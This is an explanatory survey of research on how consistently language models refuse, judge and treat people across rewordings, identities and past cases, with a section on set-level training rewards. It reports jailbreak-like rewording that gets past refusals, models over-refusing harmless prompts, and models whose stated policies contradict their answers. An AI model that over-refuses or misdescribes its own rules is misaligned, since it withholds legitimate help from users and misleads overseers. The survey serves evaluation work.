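A model can change its decision about a request even when the wording stays the same, and any test of rewording has to allow for that. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation by sending 876 direct harmful requests to each of four small open models, 20 times per request. The requests came from two standard test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The 20 attempts covered every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a seed fixes the random draws. A judging model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

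Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 83.1% of the time. But for 32% of the prompts, its 20 answers did not all get the same label. In more than half of those cases, at least 16 of the 20 answers still got the same label.

The 32% figure comes from using a larger Llama model as the judge. With Claude 3.5 Haiku judging the same answers, the figure was 27.3%. Larsen used Haiku to compare all four models.

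| Model | Answers that were refusals | Prompts with a changed decision, all 20 attempts | Same, five attempts at temperature 0 | Same, five attempts at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen 3 8B refused far more often than the other models, yet it also changed its decision on the most prompts. Some decisions changed even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness. Larsen attributes these changes partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone, which gave different labels to identical text.

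The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the roughly 35,000 answers they both labelled. Since most answers were refusals, the judges would have agreed on about 71% by chance, and their chance-corrected score is 0.62. Many of the disagreements were about whether an answer was a refusal or partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts on which a model's decision changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So on about one prompt in nine, a model complied fully on some attempts but not others.

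Stability also depends heavily on the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that Llama 3.1 8B was unstable, with fewer than 16 of 20 answers in agreement, on 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm. About 100 of the roughly 125 unstable prompts in the whole collection were about copyright, so most of the serious instability was over whether to reproduce protected text. That is less alarming than instability over weapons would be. Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently.

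### Harmful requests in other words

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models of the GPT-4 series by taking prompts that the models refuse and making small changes that kept the meaning. Across more than 3,200 runs, both models refused over 94% of the time. Yet for about a third of the original prompts, at least one altered version got something other than a refusal, often partial help. These models are closer to Assistant B than to Assistant A.

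Models that fail less than 6% of the time can still fail at least once on a third of prompts without having any special weakness. If each version of a prompt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, six or seven versions per prompt would be enough to produce that result. The kind of output the user asked for could also affect stability more than the phrasing did.

Larger changes in wording seem to have larger effects. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) used SORRY-Bench, which has 450 prompts in 45 categories of harm, and 9,000 altered versions of those prompts. The alterations include slang, misspellings and translation into other languages.

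| Model | Refused in the original wording | Refused in altered versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 19% |

These falls are probably too large because of how the study labelled the answers. Software searched each answer for 48 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted a substantial answer without any of them as compliance. Some of the altered prompts were in Chinese, but all the example phrases that Mittal gives are in English. If the whole list was in English, a refusal written in Chinese would count as compliance. The figures for o4-mini have a different problem. The cloud service that ran the model blocked some prompts before they reached it, and Mittal counted those as refusals by the model.

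None of the four models is current. o4-mini is the most stable and the only one that reasons step by step before answering, but one such model is not enough to show that the reasoning makes it more stable.

### Stated rules and actual answers

Mittal's main aim was to compare each model's behavior with its own description of its policy. For each of the 45 categories, Mittal asked the model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would put the policy in one sentence. A judging model then sorted the descriptions into absolute, conditional and adaptive rules. An absolute rule allows no exceptions. A conditional rule names circumstances in which the model will help, such as an educational purpose. An adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. Mittal then gave the model the test prompts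 in separate conversations, checked whether its answers followed the rule, and found three types of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Example | Share of each model's mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model described an absolute rule but complied | DeepSeek-V3.1 described a rule against all religious proselytizing, then wrote a post promoting Hinduism | 64–87% |
| The model complied although its stated condition was missing | Llama 3.3 70B required permission or fair use for copyrighted text, then supplied song lyrics without either | 12–30% |
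| The framing did not affect the answer as described | GPT-4.1 limited legal drafting to hypothetical, fictional or academic requests, then drafted a lease for a real house | 0–6% |

Each model's score is the share of its answers that followed its stated rule, averaged over the categories. o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama 3.3 70B about 0.25. However, o4-mini gave no usable description of its policy for 13 of the 45 categories, sometimes refusing even to discuss it, and Mittal left those categories out of o4-mini's score. Models that stated the same rule could also behave very differently. All four described an absolute rule against advice on poisoning animals, but their scores in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

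Most of the test prompts are altered, so a model's low score can reflect sensitivity to wording as well as a poor description of its own behavior. For example, GPT-4.1 described an absolute rule against helping with threats, then refused only 72 of 207 prompts. If the software missed any refusals in other languages, that would also lower the scores.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the description or the answer needs correcting. Most people would see nothing wrong with writing a post in favor of Hinduism, so DeepSeek's description looks like the mistake there. Another prompt, filed under burglary, asked how to persuade a neighbor that part of the neighbor's yard belonged to the user. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may push models to give stricter rules than they otherwise would.

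DeepSeek-V3.1 served as the judge even though it was one of the four models under test. This seems to have had little effect on how it classified the rules. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, agreed with 156 of the 180 classifications, including 43 of the 45 that concerned DeepSeek itself. Most of the disagreements were about o4-mini.

### Refusing some wordings of a harmless request

Rewording a harmless prompt can also make a model refuse when it would otherwise have answered properly. ParaGuard, the collection of harmless prompts in clusters of near-paraphrases, was built to detect this. Anonto and colleagues ran nine models on it at temperature 0, with a fixed safety instruction before each prompt, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

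They then gave every refused prompt a score called the confusion index. Software finds the five prompts closest in meaning among those that the model answered, and compares the refused prompt with each of them in three ways. Drift is how far apart the model's internal representations of the words are. Shift is how much the model's confidence in predicting the words changes. Contrast is the difference in how predictable the model finds the two prompts as a whole. The index is the average, over the five neighbors, of

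0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast.

The confusion rate is the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75. Mistral 7B refused 499 of the 10,724 harmless prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, so an ordinary over-refusal test would score them almost the same. But their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%, or about 204 refusals for Mistral and two for Qwen. Two Llama 2 models refused around 60% of the prompts, and about half of those refusals met the threshold. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15% and had a confusion rate of 29.70%.

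The confusion rate doesn't directly measure whether a model contradicts itself on near-identical requests, though Anonto and colleagues read a high rate as a sign that it does. The rate rises when the model processes a refused prompt differently from its answered neighbors, and those neighbors can come from other clusters. Models also represent words differently, which could explain part of the gap between Mistral and Qwen.

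A direct measure of stability would count the clusters in which the model refuses some wordings and answers others. With between five and six prompts per cluster, Mistral's 499 refusals could cover every prompt in about 90 clusters or one prompt in each of 499 clusters. The confusion rate would be the same in both cases, which match Assistants A and B but with harmless prompts.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were confused more often for low-risk paraphrases (about 60%) than for risky-looking ones (about 28%). But the low-risk paraphrases also shared more text with the original. Among prompts that shared little text with the original, the rates were almost the same, at 27.3% for low risk and 27.8% for high risk. Those two rates are based on only about 11 and 18 refusals, so the role of risk remains unclear.

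A user's stated role can affect refusals more consistently than their exact wording does. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a law office could run on its own computers. The models refused more often when a prompt opened with a line claiming the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court, and the effect remained when the line was reworded.

The size of the effect was less stable. On 200 English requests in the sexual content category, rewording the lawyer's line raised refusals by Apertus, an open Swiss model, from 34 to 57, and rewording the supreme court's line raised them from 29 to 55. Llama's refusals changed by only one in each case.

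### Safety warnings

Some harmless questions call for an answer that includes a warning. SAGE-Eval, the benchmark behind the threshold curve, tests 104 safety facts taken from health, safety and regulatory authorities. It has 11,297 prompts across seven domains, or about 109 for each fact. Han and colleagues explain that each prompt touches on the fact only indirectly, and the model has to bring it up. For example, a parent might mention packing aspirin while asking how to keep a feverish child comfortable on a long drive. To pass, the model would have to warn about the aspirin.

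Passing most of the prompts for a fact is not enough, because people who need a warning usually don't know it exists. Someone who gets a refusal can see it and rephrase the question, but a parent who gets advice only about the drive has no reason to ask again. If 100,000 parents mention the aspirin and the model warns 99% of them, 1,000 get no warning.

Looking at each fact separately also helps a developer find the cause of a model's failures. A model that misses every wording of a few facts may never have learned them, while one that misses a few wordings of every fact has learned the facts but doesn't always apply them. Han and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often fail to mention a relevant safety fact they have learned.

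Safe-SAGE-Eval, a companion set of harmless prompts from the same domains, detects models that attach warnings to everything or refuse to answer. For their own experiments on SAGE-Eval, Han and colleagues used three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and gpt-oss-20b.

### Translation and more recent models

Translating a prompt changes every word but should not change whether a model refuses it. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in most refusal tests, on neutral prompts about different groups of people. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity made up 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that contained the phrase "Black person". Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

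The prompts were harmless, so GPT-5.2 behaved better in Swahili. Safety training done mostly in English may have taught the model to react to particular English phrases. If so, it might also miss harmful requests in Swahili, although a test with only harmless prompts cannot show that.

*IndicSafe* (2026), which includes harmful prompts and covers South Asian languages, reports how often a model's answers to all the translations of a prompt got the same safety label. This happened for 77.1% of prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 and 85% with Grok 3, two models from 2025. Some of the differences between languages may come from imperfect translations or from the labelling.

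Most refusal figures for newer models are averages over separate prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but handled single-message harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Such averages don't show whether a model responds consistently when the same request is worded differently.

Frontier models can be fairly stable under rewording on other kinds of decision. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between two options in clinical cases, with ten attempts at each version. It reworded the phrases describing what was at stake, such as a patient's preference, at five levels of intensity. At every level, the models departed from their usual choice less than 9% of the time, compared with about 3% when the wording stayed the same, and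 the difference was not statistically significant. However, the models had to pick one of the two options and could not refuse or give partial help, and much of the instability in the refusal tests comes from those two responses.

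## Do models apply one standard across people, viewpoints and cases?

A model can pass every paraphrase test and still treat people unequally. It might score Mary's job application lower than an identical one from Mark, write a better speech for one party than for the other, or refund one customer and refuse the next under the same policy. Researchers look for these failures by changing the person, the political side or the past cases in a prompt and keeping the rest fixed.

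### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models. The researchers created pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name, and matched them to about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

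GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier field experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. One model is weak evidence about a whole generation, but the later models come from eight developers, and none significantly favored White or male names.

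These gaps understate how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The Black applicant did better in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White applicant in about 1,460, so the net gap was 3.01 points. Every later model gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, including GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant gap. Some of these differences may be noise, because models can change an answer even at temperature 0.

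The direction of gender bias can also depend on what the employer asks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them. The same models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, and four gave significantly higher scores to female names. The average effect was small, about 0.22 standard deviations, with a range from 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.38 for GPT-4o.

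In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. But the versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's.

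In a smaller test with four models, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. An employer could argue that a "technical lead" and a "people manager" are not like cases, so the effect of the name, title and pronouns is the clearer evidence of unequal treatment.

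Simple test prompts can hide a bias that appears in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet screened job candidates when instructed not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. When the prompts included details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

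### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The format of the question matters as well. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge appeals for financial help. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When they ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants. Both effects are tiny, but they are in opposite directions relative to White claimants, and an audit using only one format would have found only one of them.

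Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Models may detect that the first kind of prompt is a fairness test. But part of the increase could be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favored. Random variation raises that average even if no group does better overall.

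Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, on a base of 56%. To test how small a bias they could detect, they planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. They reliably detected the larger biases, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

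The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest effect of a name, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Being listed first is no better a reason to prefer an applicant than their name, so this is also a failure to treat like cases alike.

### Patients and people asking for advice

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, about 69 would be expected to look significant by chance if no model were biased.

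All the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a first study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered them. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models and settings, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, although the software and prompt format also varied.

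Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, which complicates tests of bias as it does tests of rewording. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of an unchanged prompt. The rate was 17.9% for caution over controlled substances. In other tests of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. We can't tell how much of that is bias without the repeat rate for the same models and cases.

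In hiring and triage, the model judges a third person. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 study by OpenAI researchers, examined fairness to the person using the chatbot, whose name it may remember from earlier conversations. The study gave the model the name in a short memory note before the question. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used the same method. It asked three models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer was breaking the law, in cases where the user's race and gender should not affect the answer.

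Using names to signal whether a user was Black or White made little difference to the answers on average. Stating the user's race or writing the question in African American English often changed them, and the change could favor either group. On legal questions, some cues made GPT-5.2 more likely to give Black users a favorable answer, and others made it less likely to.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue shifted the answers to individual questions. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of cue signaled race. Across different cues for the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. The shifts therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signaled. A test that changes only names could miss that a model gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect.

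### Opposing political viewpoints

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test where a model does the same task for two opposing sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. A grading model reads both answers together and judges whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair would score badly, even if neither answer looked biased on its own.

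The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, so the conditions were not quite equal. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed.

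Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with its verdict on 92% of the pairs that both graded. If each grader passed about 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes passing pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

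Human readers may notice a slant that this test does not measure. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when answering a neutral question.

Treating the two sides equally is not always right either. In some of Anthropic's prompts, the user asks what research supports a position. If the research favors one side, two answers that present equally strong evidence would mislead someone, so the prompts are not alike in that respect.

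OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead grades each answer separately. It uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, offers a personal opinion, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. OpenAI reports scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for earlier ones. Charged liberal prompts led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

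Grading each answer separately can catch a fault that both sides' answers share, such as flattering every user's politics, which a paired comparison might miss. But separate grading can miss a difference in quality between two acceptable answers, and OpenAI's five prompts on a topic ask for different things. On immigration, the mildly liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Any difference in their scores could come from the question rather than the slant.

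OpenAI's test also checks whether its models follow a published rule, because the grading criteria reflect the standard of objectivity in the company's Model Spec. Mittal's study of refusals instead compared models with their own descriptions of their policies. OpenAI's score can't be read as a rate of violations, because even the reference answers the company created to illustrate the standard score above zero. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

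Anthropic still reports tests of political even-handedness in its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Claude Opus 5 card describes the model's results on a group of tests covering bias, user wellbeing and child safety as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results on a similar group as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. Because each summary covers several topics at once, it could hide an improvement or a decline in even-handedness.

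### Keeping to one position

A model can serve both sides equally well and still contradict itself when asked for its own view. Moore and colleagues tested for this with ValueConsistency, their 2024 collection of questions. It has several related questions on each topic, along with paraphrases, different question formats and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They converted each answer into probabilities of supporting and opposing the topic, then measured how far these lay on average from a central point. Identical answers score 0, and complete reversals on a question with two options score about 0.46.

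Llama 3's inconsistency score across related questions was about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights. Its average on controversial US topics was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants and 0.12 for the version of Llama 3 before fine-tuning. However, related questions do not always call for the same answer. Someone can think that euthanasia is wrong and also that it should be legal, and this measure would count that as inconsistency.

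Two of the models were more consistent on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, by 27% and 57%, although Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how consistent a model will be in conversation.

### Past decisions under one rule

Companies that use a model to decide refunds or claims often show it similar past cases along with the written policy. Those examples should help the model apply the policy evenly. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the facts of past cases or to their recorded decisions.

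The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb and Steam, and wrote requests that could reasonably be approved or denied. In one, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. They then wrote versions of each request with a few facts changed. Some clearly warranted approval under the policy, such as one with no hot water for the whole stay, and others warranted denial, such as one where the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour.

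The main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each of 65 requests alongside three past cases that were near-copies of it. The researchers changed either the facts of the past cases or their recorded decisions, which could be wrong. The table shows the share of requests DeepSeek approved. With no past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
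| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised approval by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, approval was about 24 points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. The researchers offer two explanations. The model may use the strong cases to work out what the new request lacks, or it may raise its standard after seeing them, so that having only ten minutes of hot water seems a minor inconvenience compared with having none.

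Some uses of recorded decisions are defensible. Yao and colleagues mention a legal theory on which a court must follow an earlier ruling whenever the side it favored has an equal or stronger case now. If Airbnb had refunded a guest whose shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guest with ten minutes of hot water would have a stronger claim and should get a refund too.

Under the same theory, the denial of a weak case should not affect a new request. The guests who left the tap running deserved to be denied, and their denial is no reason to refuse someone who turned it off. Yet recording a denial for the weak cases cut DeepSeek's approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%, nearly as large a fall as for the strong cases, where a denial would have been a reason to refuse the new request.

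Treating like cases alike means making the same decision when two cases share the facts that the policy makes relevant. A model that copies an outcome without regard to those facts does not do this. DeepSeek extended a denial to requests that lacked the facts justifying it, so it treated unlike cases alike. It also treated like cases differently, because two guests with identical requests could get different answers if the records next to them differed.

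The researchers repeated the test with six other models. They also used a second set of near-copies that changed only the facts relevant to the disputed point, and the table shows those results in brackets. The second column shows the effect of changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved. The third shows the effect of replacing weak cases with strong ones when no decisions were recorded. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

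| Model | Effect of recorded decisions, in points | Effect of facts, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 (+51.9) | −23.8 (−12.1*) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 (+31.3) | −22.1 (−13.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 (+23.1) | −27.2 (−31.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* (−3.6*) | −19.0 (−40.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 (+36.4) | −19.5 (−30.3) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* (+2.3*) | −12.8 (−25.1) |
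| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* (−7.9) | −27.2 (−41.0) |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions, but the facts of the past cases still affected their answers. An average effect near zero can also result from changes that cancel out. In the second set, for example, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

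Prompting only partly reduced the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek. Telling it to decide only from the policy and the facts lowered the effect from 39.0 points to 29.1, and warning it that past decisions might be wrong lowered the effect to 21.8.

When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions had an effect of only 6.3 points on DeepSeek, which was not significant. DeepSeek's copying depended on a close resemblance between the cases, but cases that closely resemble each other can still differ in the one fact that decides the outcome under the policy.

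In another test, a keyword search chose the past cases from a store of 780, as a company's software might. Reversing every recorded decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points toward the wrong decisions. Opus and Sol showed no significant shift, but they agreed with human judges less often when they saw correctly decided past cases than when they saw none, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively. The judges' answers are not a firm standard, because the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests they judged.

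These effects are probably larger than a company would see across all its requests, because the researchers chose requests on which DeepSeek had given mixed answers. But DeepSeek decided 41 of the 65 requests fairly consistently in further trials without past cases, and the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those requests by 41.5 points.

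## How does a reward on a set differ from a reward on one answer?

If a developer had a perfect grader of single answers, training on its scores would make the model consistent without a set-level reward. For example, if the grader gives one point for each refusal of a harmful prompt and none for anything else, a model earns the maximum only by refusing every wording of every harmful request, and so treats all the wordings alike.

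Rewarding answers one at a time for correctness can provide most of the improvement in consistency, even when the model still makes mistakes. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to pick the better of two chatbot responses, then checked whether it picked the same one after they swapped the order. On MT-Bench, the untrained model did so for 25.2% of pairs. Training that mainly rewarded correct choices, one answer at a time, raised this to 80.6%. Their full method, which also rewards consistency and compares answers across the two orders, reached 88.0%, so the simpler training achieved about 55 of the 63 points of improvement. On a harder test, JudgeBench, the simpler training raised consistency less, from 34.8% to 56.1%, and the model was right only 48.2% of the time. The full method added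 just two more points of consistency.

A developer can also decide in advance how the model should treat each equivalence set, and give each answer a point if it matches that decision. Consistency training does something similar when it uses the model's answer to the plain prompt as the target. This again scores answers one at a time, but somebody has to choose the target.

### Where separate grades fall short

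Random mistakes by the grader are a fairly mild problem. A grader that mislabels 5% of answers at random still gives refusals 0.95 points on average and other answers 0.05, so training favors refusals under every wording. A grader whose standard shifts with the wording is much worse, because rewarding refusals under one phrasing and compliance under another will train the model to be inconsistent.

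Many developers grade answers with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models and judging set-ups on 1,097 cases. Each case has four responses to one task in different styles, and prompts that ask for a particular style in three phrasings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the models that give each response a numerical score, ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings only 57.95% of the time. When asked to rank all four responses directly, Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, was about as accurate on pairs of responses, but its rankings were identical across the three phrasings only 16.34% of the time.

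Some of the larger model's instability may come from shuffling the responses before each ranking. The measure is also strict, because it counts swapping the two worst responses as a change. The test covers style, not refusals, so it doesn't measure how often a reward model's judgment about whether to refuse changes.

Even a perfect grader of individual answers would not ensure consistency if several answers were acceptable. If answering a request and declining it both deserve full marks, a model that answers one wording and declines another gets full marks. *Sample What You Say* (2026) deals with a related case, in which the model must draw an outcome at random. "Heads" is a valid result for a fair coin, but a model that says "heads" every time is not simulating one, and grading answers one at a time cannot reveal this. *MaD-RL* (2026) makes the general point that rewards on individual answers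 do not directly control how often each kind of answer appears.

Other properties are comparisons by definition, such as whether Mary and Mark get the same score for identical job applications, or whether two parties get equally good essays. A grader that sees only one of the two answers cannot check these properties.

### Which rewards count as set-level?

A score computed from several answers can still be equivalent to a per-response reward. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) made this distinction when it introduced a framework called set reinforcement learning. A later note, *Set Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version for language models. Write f(x, y₁, …, yₙ) for the score of n answers to a prompt x. The score is set-level only if no single-answer score g(x, y) has the same average value for every possible model. Here g must be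 fixed in advance, so it cannot depend on the model being trained.

A case with two answers shows how the definition works. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a prompt. Any single-answer score that depends only on this decision has the average value

p × g(refuse) + (1 − p) × g(comply),

which is a straight line when plotted against p. If the average value of a score for two answers is a curve, no single-answer score can reproduce it. The table gives each refusal one point and each compliance none.

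| Score for two answers | Average value | Set-level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the two | p | No |
| Maximum, 1 if either is a refusal | 1 − (1 − p)² | Yes |
| Minimum, 1 if both are refusals | p² | Yes |
| Agreement, 1 if the decisions match | p² + (1 − p)² | Yes |

The maximum corresponds to the any-pass rate and the minimum to the all-pass rate. The agreement score is lowest when p is 0.5 and highest when p is 0 or 1, so training on it pushes a model that refuses 60% of the time toward always refusing, and one that refuses 40% of the time toward never refusing.

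One can turn agreement into a single-answer score by giving each refusal points equal to the chance that a second answer will match it. A refusal is then worth 0.9 points if the model refuses 90% of the time and 0.1 points if it refuses 10% of the time. *Poly-EPO* points out that this kind of rewriting is always possible, but excludes it because the score changes as the model learns.

By this definition, some rewards for consistency are not set-level. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains a judging model so that its verdict under a whole set of rules fits its verdicts under the individual rules. The researchers collected the single-rule verdicts once, from the model before training, so the reward scores each new verdict against a fixed target.

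### How training divides the credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer y to a prompt x, and training then changes the model's internal numbers in proportion to

(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here r(x, y) is the reward and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. The difference r − b is the advantage, and the update makes the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from the aim of maximizing the average reward. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one makes individual updates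 less noisy.

For a set-level reward, the update becomes

(f(x, y₁, …, yₙ) − b) × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | x)].

Every answer in the set now gets the same reward. Under the maximum, for example, an answer that complies gets as much credit as a refusal in the same set. This averages out over many sets, because refusals appear more often in high-scoring sets, but sampling enough sets takes a lot of compute.

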